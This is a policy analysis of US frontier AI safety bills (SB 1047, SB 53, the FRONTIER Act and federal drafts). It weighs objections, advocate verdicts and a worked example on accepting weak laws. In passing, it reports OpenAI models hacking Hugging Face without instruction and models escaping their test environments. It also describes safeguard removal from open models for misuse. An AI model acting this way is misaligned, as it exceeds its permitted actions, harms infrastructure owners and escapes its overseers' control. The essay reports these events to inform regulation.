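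Some groups close to industry liked the idea of audits. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) gave the view of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. She called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts so far and said licensed auditors were among the features that moved "in the right direction".

### Start-ups

Criticising SB 1047 in August 2024, Andrew Ng asked KQED whether Californians wanted start-ups to write code and build products or to hire "lawyers and hiring auditors and hiring consultants". Very few start-ups would have needed to hire them under the bill, because a new model was covered only if its developer spent more than $100 million on computing to train it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer only if it used at least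 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The test for fine-tuning exempted more fine-tuning than the $10 million figure suggests. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the price at which the two tests for new models coincide, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. The price of computing would have had to fall to a third of that level before the $10 million test made any difference. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, so the state agency could never have extended the law to a company with a small budget.

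The table applies three of the texts to imaginary companies.

| Company | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty employees; spends $3 million adapting an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Revenue of $60 million; spends $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a covered model | All the duties of a developer | At most a basic model card and incident reports | No framework or audit |
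| No revenue; has raised $2 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $300 million | All the duties of a developer | Basic model card and incident reports | No framework or audit |

Most start-ups resemble the first company. The third is also a start-up, and SB 1047 would have imposed real costs on it, but a company that can spend $300 million on computing can afford an auditor. Legislators have since gone further than the start-up objection required, by including revenue tests in later laws that exempt even the third company from most duties.

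The thresholds do not address another of Ng's objections. He thought the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general would stop large companies from sharing open software with small ones, so a start-up with no legal duties of its own could still lose the free model it had built its product on.

### Open models that other people modify

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before the amendments, supporting the bill's goals but asking for changes "so that it does not harm the open-source community". Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face runs a site where developers share open-weight models.

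A developer that releases a model openly cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and other people can remove its safeguards with further training. A law that made the developer responsible for everything done with every copy would in effect ban open release. SB 1047's final text was much narrower. It required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled, and it made whoever heavily modified a model responsible for the modified version.

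Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model. A second company spends $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations turning it into a biology model. The second company becomes the developer of a new model and has to assess it. A criminal then spends $50,000 removing the original model's refusals and uses that model to attack a power grid. The original developer may be liable, but only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

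Developers of open models disliked this remaining duty, but the sponsors could not have dropped it without defeating the bill's purpose. Removing safeguards costs little money, so a law that did not cover inexpensive modifications would have left out the most likely way for an open model to cause a catastrophe. Developers could still have published any model that would not be dangerous with its safeguards removed.

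In 2024 this was mostly a question about the future. Meta's largest open model that summer took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Open models have since come close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If that gap holds, in early 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

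Both sides can use these figures. Open releases now carry more of the risk that SB 1047 was meant to control, but the leading open models are Chinese, and an American law that discouraged American companies from publishing weights would leave the Chinese ones available for download. A duty to test before release harms open developers less than liability for later misuse does, because they can complete the tests while they still control the model. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal safety standards to address open models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

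### Vague wording, identity checks and compelled speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in March 2024 that the language of an early version of SB 1047 was imprecise (EFF, 2024). Its example was phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails. Someone can add the malicious link after a model has written the email, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. The legal worry mostly disappeared when the bill was narrowed to mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and harms of similar gravity. The technical point still applies to any rule about what a model must refuse.

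EFF also objected to the checks on customers of large computing clusters. Operators would have had to collect personal information, keep records for seven years and hand them to the state on request. The industry coalition agreed with EFF about privacy and added that customers might leave American cloud companies.

These identity checks would have affected few people, since they applied only to customers buying about $100 million worth of computing power, and customers that large are rarely anonymous anyway. The checks were also a good way to find a developer hiding from the law, which would have to rent its computers from somebody. Wiener kept them in the final text. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act put their duties on developers instead, which avoids the privacy objection but gives up this way of finding a developer that does not come forward.

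The objection that frontier bills compel speech seems to have played little part in the public debate, but it could matter in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In September 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

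A developer could make the same objection to a duty to publish its view of whether its model might cause a catastrophe. It would have a weaker case against having to state facts, such as the release date or whether an outsider tested the model. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting each developer write its own framework. A legislature could reduce it further by having developers send their assessments to officials confidentially, but then journalists and watchdogs would have less to compare with a company's conduct.

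### Future catastrophes and present harms

NetChoice (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". It said that nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties and that the legislature could pass laws against people who misused AI. Ng likewise told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks instead of "concrete risks of actual applications".

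Amendments cannot satisfy this objection, since the bills exist to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. Nathan Calvin replied that people could support SB 1047 without believing in a murderous machine, because they could worry about hackers and foreign states using AI to take down infrastructure or design biological weapons. NetChoice is right that no AI model has caused mass casualties yet. But its remedy of punishing the bad actor assumes that there is one, and no criminal had told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face when they did so.

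Consumer and civil rights groups complain instead that AI is already harming people while Congress discusses catastrophes. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters asked Congress not to support or amend the June draft. He wanted it to pass bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, dangerous chatbots, data centres and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

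Safety advocates can answer that a law on frontier models does not legally prevent Congress from passing a law on scams. But Congress has limited time, and a long fight over one bill may well keep another from getting a vote. Preemption makes the conflict much sharper, because the federal law could then cancel state protections against the harms that consumer groups care about.

More than 130 organisations made that case in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. They included unions, musicians' groups, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 1047, and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed. The signatories called the draft's provisions on audit rules and state enforcement legitimate and did not oppose its safety duties. Much like safety advocates, they complained that the draft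 would not "require a single company to actually make its product safe".

They thought almost any rule about a model's behaviour could count as a rule about development, because companies mostly make models safe through training. When California considered AB 1064, a bill to keep harmful chatbots away from children, critics said it would force companies to change how they trained their models. A company might not even have to win in court, because an attorney general with a small budget might never bring a case that could take years to litigate.

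Some of the letter's examples are weaker, such as state laws that require a self-driving car to be able to stop safely before anyone may operate it. The draft preserved state laws on deployment and use, so states would have had a good defence for these. But the argument about the cost of lawsuits still holds, because a state has to pay for its defence even when it is a good one.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, also objected to preemption, not to the duties on developers. It warned that the draft would block state privacy, anti-discrimination and AI safety laws, and Jina John, its senior policy counsel, said that Congress must not give technology companies "a blank check". The ACLU, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, did not sign the Demand Progress letter, but the ACLU's statement shows that not signing does not mean approval.

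Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticized the draft on two grounds. Its AI counsel, J.B. Branch, called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He also told the Washington Examiner that the new duties were "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Congress could meet the second objection with funding, and the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI was a start. The first objection was harder to meet because the sponsors thought preemption was necessary to win Republican and industry support.

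The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause gave these groups much of what they had asked for, but it did not resolve the Consumer Federation's objection, because a bill about catastrophic risk will always leave most scams and unfair prices to other laws.

### Legislators who want a federal law, a lighter law or a stronger one

Three Californian members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, helped the campaign against SB 1047 in 2024. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". One argument against it was that a state should not regulate risks to national security. Microsoft took no position on the bill but told KQED that it would prefer federal legislation. Wiener replied that he was only requiring companies to do the safety testing "that they have repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

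Two years later, Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law, so "leave it to Congress" is now a weaker reason for a state to wait. Drafters of a state bill can test whether opponents mean this objection by adding a clause that ends each state duty once an equally strict federal one takes effect. Opponents who only want the rules to be federal should welcome that clause, but those who want no rules will still oppose the bill.

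The most common objection from Republican leaders in Congress is that regulation would slow American companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would mean "we will lose our edge to China". Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any state law contains a moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025 to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that held them back, though he has since worked on a safety bill.

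The objection is stronger against a power to suspend models. If the best Chinese open model is three months behind, a 45-day suspension would use up about half of the suspended model's lead. But it would not hold back other American developers, and the FRONTIER Act allows a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, thinks Congress can control the gravest risks "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters).

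Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, suggested that the industry work out its own rules first, and that Congress could then write some of them into law. SB 53 did something similar when it turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. President Trump called concern about AI wiping out humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, an objection that redrafting a bill will not resolve.

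Some Democrats thought the federal drafts were too weak. On the day the Great American AI Act draft appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer refused to support it. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", but did not name a provision they wanted to add. A few days later, Lieu told reporters that there were "a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1. He also criticised the sponsors for publishing the draft before they had built a consensus.

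Lieu and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, have their own bill, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A suspension power was added to the FRONTIER Act in July, which moved it closer to Lieu's position. By September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts. Sponsors can answer the complaint that a bill is too weak more easily than the complaint that it is too narrow, because a shutdown power takes only a few pages to add, while covering jobs, privacy and children as well would require many more votes and committees.

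### Campaign money and opinion polls

Legislators also have to think about elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan while he waited for Governor Hochul's decision on the RAISE Act.

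An affiliated group's early advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. They were not about AI safety, which suggests that the group doubted voters would turn against him for regulating AI. Whatever happened to Bores, a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like RAISE has to consider the threat of a similar campaign. Safety advocates have money too, though less of it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

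Polls usually find that the public favours regulation, but the result depends heavily on the question. In early August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about SB 1047. The institute described the bill as one that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Sixty-five percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with a margin of error of about five points.

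A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. In its question, the Chamber warned of a new state agency, jobs leaving California, and small start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying bureaucrats. The bill's thresholds make the claim about small start-ups false, so the poll mostly measured opinion of a different bill. The institute's question was closer to the bill's text but mentioned none of the costs.

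In a later survey, conducted in spring 2025 for a think tank concerned with competition against China, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Eighty percent said yes, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The result is awkward for legislators who say they oppose regulation to avoid falling behind. But they can learn little from it about particular amendments, since a voter can favour safety rules without having an opinion on audits or preemption.

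### The Senate talks

The talks between Thune, Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar offered the best chance of a bipartisan safety bill in 2026. Besides a duty of care, they discussed allowing the Commerce Secretary to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and to send government auditors to test their products. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 10 September the senators and Cantwell disagreed about how far the bill should go.

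Senators Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about which risks to cover. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reports that Cruz described a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell wanted to include cyberattacks, and her own framework, published in October, added loss of control and models that escape their test environments. A law limited to biological and nuclear threats would not have covered the July hack.

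Legislators also differed over who should judge a model. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, under standards that a federal agency would set and update. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz spoke of a role for "independent judges". A bill could have experts do the testing and a judge make the final decision.

Whether to override state laws was harder to settle. The negotiators' plan would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, while Cantwell opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. She was not one of the three negotiators, but as the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, she could make it much harder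 to pass.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, which ruled out a committee vote before the election.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked both candidates to have a plan ready on the first day. Hickenlooper himself wants independent evaluation and support for open-source innovation, and would consider a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

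Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes, including eleven Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. The Republicans most likely to join them are those, like Thune, who accept that Congress should act on catastrophic risk but disagree about the terms.

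## How advocates reach a verdict: a first step, a ceiling, or worse than nothing

Any safety bill that can get 60 votes in the Senate will probably be weaker than most safety advocates want, so they will have to decide whether to support it anyway. They faced the same decision over the federal drafts of 2026. In July, Bullock wrote that the draft Great American AI Act was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. In the second judgment, he was weighing the draft's benefits against the loss of the state laws it would cancel or prevent.

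### Choosing the comparison

An advocate can compare a narrowed bill with the original version, with no bill at all, or with a stronger law that might pass later. New York's RAISE Act looks strong compared with California's SB 53 but weak compared with the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which banned unreasonably risky releases.

Comparing a narrowed bill with the original is a poor guide to what advocates should do next, though it comes naturally to people who spent months defending the original. Once a sponsor has dropped a release ban, opposing the rest of the bill brings the ban back only if enough legislators, and the governor, would accept it. The original is still useful evidence of what might pass. In New York, the governor was unwilling to sign a ban even though the legislature was willing to vote for one.

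Comparing a bill with no bill is hard because states, courts and federal officials keep acting while Congress does nothing. Bullock expected states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, so he counted the loss of those future laws against the June draft. An advocate who expected little more from the states could have read the same clause and supported the draft.

Comparing a bill with a later law requires a forecast, and forecasts about Congress are often wrong. According to the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Seven weeks later, after talks with many of the draft's critics, the sponsors had turned it into the FRONTIER Act. Bullock had found the Commission's criticism misguided, and asked which bill did meet the moment if the most ambitious federal plan so far did not.

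### A worked example

Suppose having no law is worth 0, a weak law 2 and a strong law 10. These values and the probabilities that follow are invented.

Suppose a weak law is worth 2 and a strong one is worth 10. If advocates defeat the weak law, they have a 30 percent chance of getting a strong one later, so refusal is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If they accept the weak law, they have 2, and a strong law would add 8. With a 20 percent chance of a strong law afterwards, acceptance is worth 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6, which is better than refusal. With a 5 percent chance, it is worth only 2.4, which is worse. The two choices break even at 12.5 percent.

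An advocate can therefore believe that a weak law makes a strong one much less likely and still have good reason to support the weak one. In this example, accepting the weak law could cut the chance of a strong one by more than half and still be the better choice.

Preemption can make refusal the better choice. Suppose the weak federal law would displace existing state laws worth 1.5. If advocates refuse it, they keep the state laws in the 70 percent of cases where no strong law follows. This adds 1.05 to the value of refusal, bringing it to 4.05, while acceptance is still worth 3.6 at a 20 percent chance. If the weak law were a federal floor, accepting it would leave the state laws in place, and acceptance would easily be the better choice at 20 percent.

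| | No state laws at stake | Weak law displaces state laws worth 1.5 | Weak law leaves those state laws in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with a 30 percent chance of a strong law | 3 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Accept, with a 20 percent chance afterwards | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Accept, with a 5 percent chance afterwards | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Chance at which the choices break even | 12.5 percent | About 26 percent | About 8 percent |

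The example leaves out time. A weak law starts to reduce risk while advocates are still waiting for a strong one, and a catastrophe during the wait could be irreversible. Suppose each law's value builds up evenly over ten years and a strong law could not arrive until the fifth year. With no state laws at stake, the value of refusal falls from 3 to 1.8, because a strong law would work for only six of the ten years. Acceptance is worth at least 2, even if it ruins every chance of a strong law. With preemption and a 20 percent chance, refusal and acceptance are worth nearly the same, at 3.03 and 2.96. In practice the weak law would have less of a head start, because the FRONTIER Act's audits would take almost two years to produce their first reports.

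It also leaves out bargaining. An advocate can oppose a bill and name the changes that would win their support, as Bullock did in July. If amendments raised the value of the weak law from 2 to 4, accepting it would be better than refusing it, even with preemption and only a 1 percent chance of a strong law later. Nobody can reliably tell a 12 percent chance from a 20 percent one, so advocates will often gain more by improving the bill than by refining their forecasts.

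One group's refusal to support a bill may not affect whether it passes. A group that opposes a bill certain to pass may lose its influence over the final text and gain nothing in return.

### Whether weak laws have led to stronger ones

Supporters of SB 53 said it would be a first step, and other legislators did build on it. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and that the rules in New York and Illinois were substantially the same as California's. Illinois added audits, and the federal draft added licensed auditors and let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and model cards.

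New York is the main evidence against the claim. Governor Hochul used the text of California's SB 53 to replace a stronger bill the legislature had already passed. SB 53 gave a reluctant governor a finished alternative that another large state had already accepted, though it did not legally prevent New York from going further. If SB 53 had not existed, she might have signed more of the legislature's bill, or vetoed it.

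In two of the three places, legislators copied SB 53 and added to it. This does not prove that SB 53 caused the additions. Representative Lori Trahan has said Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the federal draft, so she might have wanted audits even if California had passed nothing. SB 53 probably made the drafting quicker, and it gave legislators evidence that companies could tolerate the basic duties.

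California has not yet taken a second step. The report that Newsom released in November 2026 proposes stronger standards in response to models escaping their test environments, but the legislature has not enacted them.

In other fields, some modest first laws were followed by stricter ones within a few years, while others stayed in place for decades. Congress passed modest air pollution laws in 1963 and 1967 and a far stricter one in 1970, when public concern about the environment was high. Congress's 1976 chemical safety law let companies keep selling about 60,000 existing substances without a safety review. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the government's ban on asbestos, which made the law's weakness obvious, but Congress took another 25 years to rewrite it.

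The history of cigarette warnings supports both those who see a narrowed bill as a first step and those who see it as a ceiling. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on packets and barred the states from requiring any other. By 1970 Congress had strengthened the warning and voted to ban cigarette advertising on television and radio, but states still cannot require their own warnings on packets.

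These few cases are not enough to estimate the probabilities that the worked example needs. They do suggest that replacing a weak law takes both evidence that it has failed and legislators who want to return to the subject. A law that stops states from acting removes one source of pressure on legislators to return to it.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters disagree about whether more legislation should follow it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it "only the first step" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described it as "what right-sized AI governance looks like" in a collection of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If Congress passes the act with votes from people who agree with Hammond, advocates may need a different coalition to strengthen it.

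### Whether to wait for a better moment

The incidents of 2026 gave advocates a reason to ask for stronger legislation. Hashim pointed out that the sponsors published the June draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act when AI safety mattered much less in politics. Over the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and AI company employees warned of disaster. Ted Lieu's office cites a statement by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies, who asked the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Hashim concluded that this was the time for stronger federal bills, and that Anthropic's weaker draft could waste the opportunity.

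Leicht had warned against waiting in an essay before the midterm elections. He expected public concern to favour causes such as child safety, and argued that a new Congress, sworn in on 3 January 2027, would arrive late given how fast AI was progressing. He also argued that even sympathetic Democrats would probably fail to get a partisan bill through the Senate.

Events since then partly support him. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz cancelled a committee markup, a session for amending and voting on bills, that he had scheduled before the August recess, to focus on child safety legislation. In late September, after the Hugging Face hack and the employees' warnings, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) still predicted no serious action before the election, and said Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively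 toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs. Democrats have since won both chambers, but they still need Republican votes in the Senate.

However, waiting did produce better proposals. The updated FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both set a federal floor. One of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, and she praised the plan because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Passing the Senate would take many more Republicans, but her support shows that a federal floor can win Republican support.

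Advocates who expect AI to advance quickly have less time to wait for a strong law. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If Clark is right, advocates who hold out until 2028 for a strong law may get it too late. A weak law could also come too late. If the July text of the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, developers would not have to publish federal frameworks until 2028. Advocates who share Clark's expectations should therefore care a great deal about when each duty begins and whether the law includes emergency powers that apply at once.

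Fast progress also makes a rigid law more harmful. Anthropic's October draft would have displaced state frontier laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI as saying that a law displacing so many state rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

### What happens without a federal law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The department was responding to a vulnerability whose severity was disputed.

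Bullock objected to the lack of due process. He also objected that officials had apparently not foreseen the problem and had improvised a response on potentially doubtful legal grounds. He did not say whether the order was wise. According to Lawfare's October article on the administration's "de facto" licensing system, Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Bullock thought the order showed what advocates would get if they rejected every federal bill. National security officials would decide each case as it came up, without the staff and procedures that only Congress can provide. Leicht gave a similar reason for liking the FRONTIER Act. In a comment published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, he said federal third-party evaluation could quickly build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles".

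The act would have made the June decision more orderly. Commerce could still have suspended the model the same day if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would have had to follow the act's time limits and justify the order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. The same Secretary of Commerce would have made the decision, so the procedure would not have guaranteed better judgement. Bullock thought a legal framework might be worth having even if Commerce used it badly at first, because the Trump administration could become more willing to act as evidence of the risks grew.

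But the June order also shows that the government can already remove a dangerous model quickly. An advocate who mainly wants someone to be able to stop a reckless release has to count that power, however crude, as part of the status quo. A bill that adds many new duties can therefore still be worse than nothing if it weakens existing powers to stop a release. Nathan Calvin made this kind of objection to Anthropic's draft, saying it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim reports that Calvin wrote on X that the draft made him "viscerally angry". If, as Anthropic says, the draft would have left export controls alone, the worst loss of those powers would have been in the state courts and legislatures.

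### Advocates who want a ban

Some advocates think none of these bills addresses the main danger. ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity. Writing for the group in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that policies not aimed directly at superintelligence "will predictably fail". They want an international agreement that bans it everywhere, lets countries inspect one another, and penalizes those that break the rules, for example with sanctions.

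In their essay, they oppose a ban on new American data centres and do not mention the FRONTIER Act. The act would still fail their test, because a developer could keep building more powerful models as long as it published its framework, hired auditors and avoided an imminent catastrophic risk.

One of their arguments against the data centre ban also applies to laws that use a computing threshold. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000 and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, but better methods also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability. A threshold that officials cannot lower would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

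Leahy and Alfour want governments to regulate and monitor what they call precursors to superintelligence, including computing power and today's AI systems. A federal law on audits and incident reports could help with that monitoring. They would have reason to oppose it only if it displaced a more useful measure or persuaded legislators that they had already dealt with the problem.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The pause in his bill would last until a new federal agency had written rules and could review models. Companies would then need to pass the agency's review, which is close to a licensing system. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to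 20 years in prison.

The worked example helps explain why these advocates are so reluctant to compromise. If a weak law is worth only 0.1 instead of 2, accepting it breaks even with refusing it when acceptance leaves about a 29 percent chance of a later ban, almost the same as the 30 percent chance after refusal. They should then reject any weak law that makes a ban even slightly less likely. But if the law displaces nothing and does not affect the chance of a ban, they lose nothing by letting it pass.

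### Verdicts on the federal bills

The table lists the main verdicts and what each advocate seems to have compared the text with. Bullock, Leicht and Calvin's verdicts on the FRONTIER Act come from the reactions that Trahan's office collected.

| Who | Text | Verdict | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | June draft | Net-negative as written, but worth fixing | State laws that might pass by 2029 |
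| Brad Carson, ARI | June draft | A "generational mistake" to displace state laws | States free to regulate new harms |
| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | June draft | Does not justify preemption | State laws on child safety and consumer protection |
| Bullock | FRONTIER Act, July | The best AI safety bill introduced anywhere | All earlier bills |
| Anton Leicht, Carnegie Endowment | FRONTIER Act, July | A good bill | Improvised action by the executive branch |
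| Nathan Calvin, Encode AI | FRONTIER Act, July | A step in the right direction | June draft |
| ARI | FRONTIER Act, July | Better, but needs critical changes | June draft |
| Hashim | Anthropic's draft, October | Too weak, and likely to prevent stronger rules | FRONTIER Act and existing law |

Bullock's verdict changed most. He had predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the June draft or stop opposing it if its preemption were clearly one-to-one. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption clause, and several critics became supporters. Steinhauser had told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and the July text came much closer to doing so.

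Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, so its collection contains no outright opponents. In its own statement, ARI also found the FRONTIER Act better than the draft, but objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Someone who cares most about stopping dangerous releases could dispute Bullock's claim that the act was the best safety bill in any jurisdiction, because SB 1047 would have let a judge block a release even without an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock gives more weight to the federal government's staff and its ability to write detailed rules.

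Bullock was probably right that Congress should not have passed the June draft unchanged. It would have displaced a wide range of state laws, including some that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the sponsors soon produced a better draft. The July text is a closer call because its narrower preemption makes the new federal powers look like a good trade, but the gap before the federal duties begin is a serious and unnecessary fault. Advocates had good reason to support the bill while demanding that the sponsors close that gap.

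If the full text of the November update matches its summary, the case for supporting it is even stronger, because states could add whatever Congress left out. Anyone who opposed it on safety grounds would have to argue that passing it would use up Congress's willingness to act and make a strong federal law much less likely. That happened with chemicals and could happen here, but states would be free to pass stricter laws while Congress delayed.
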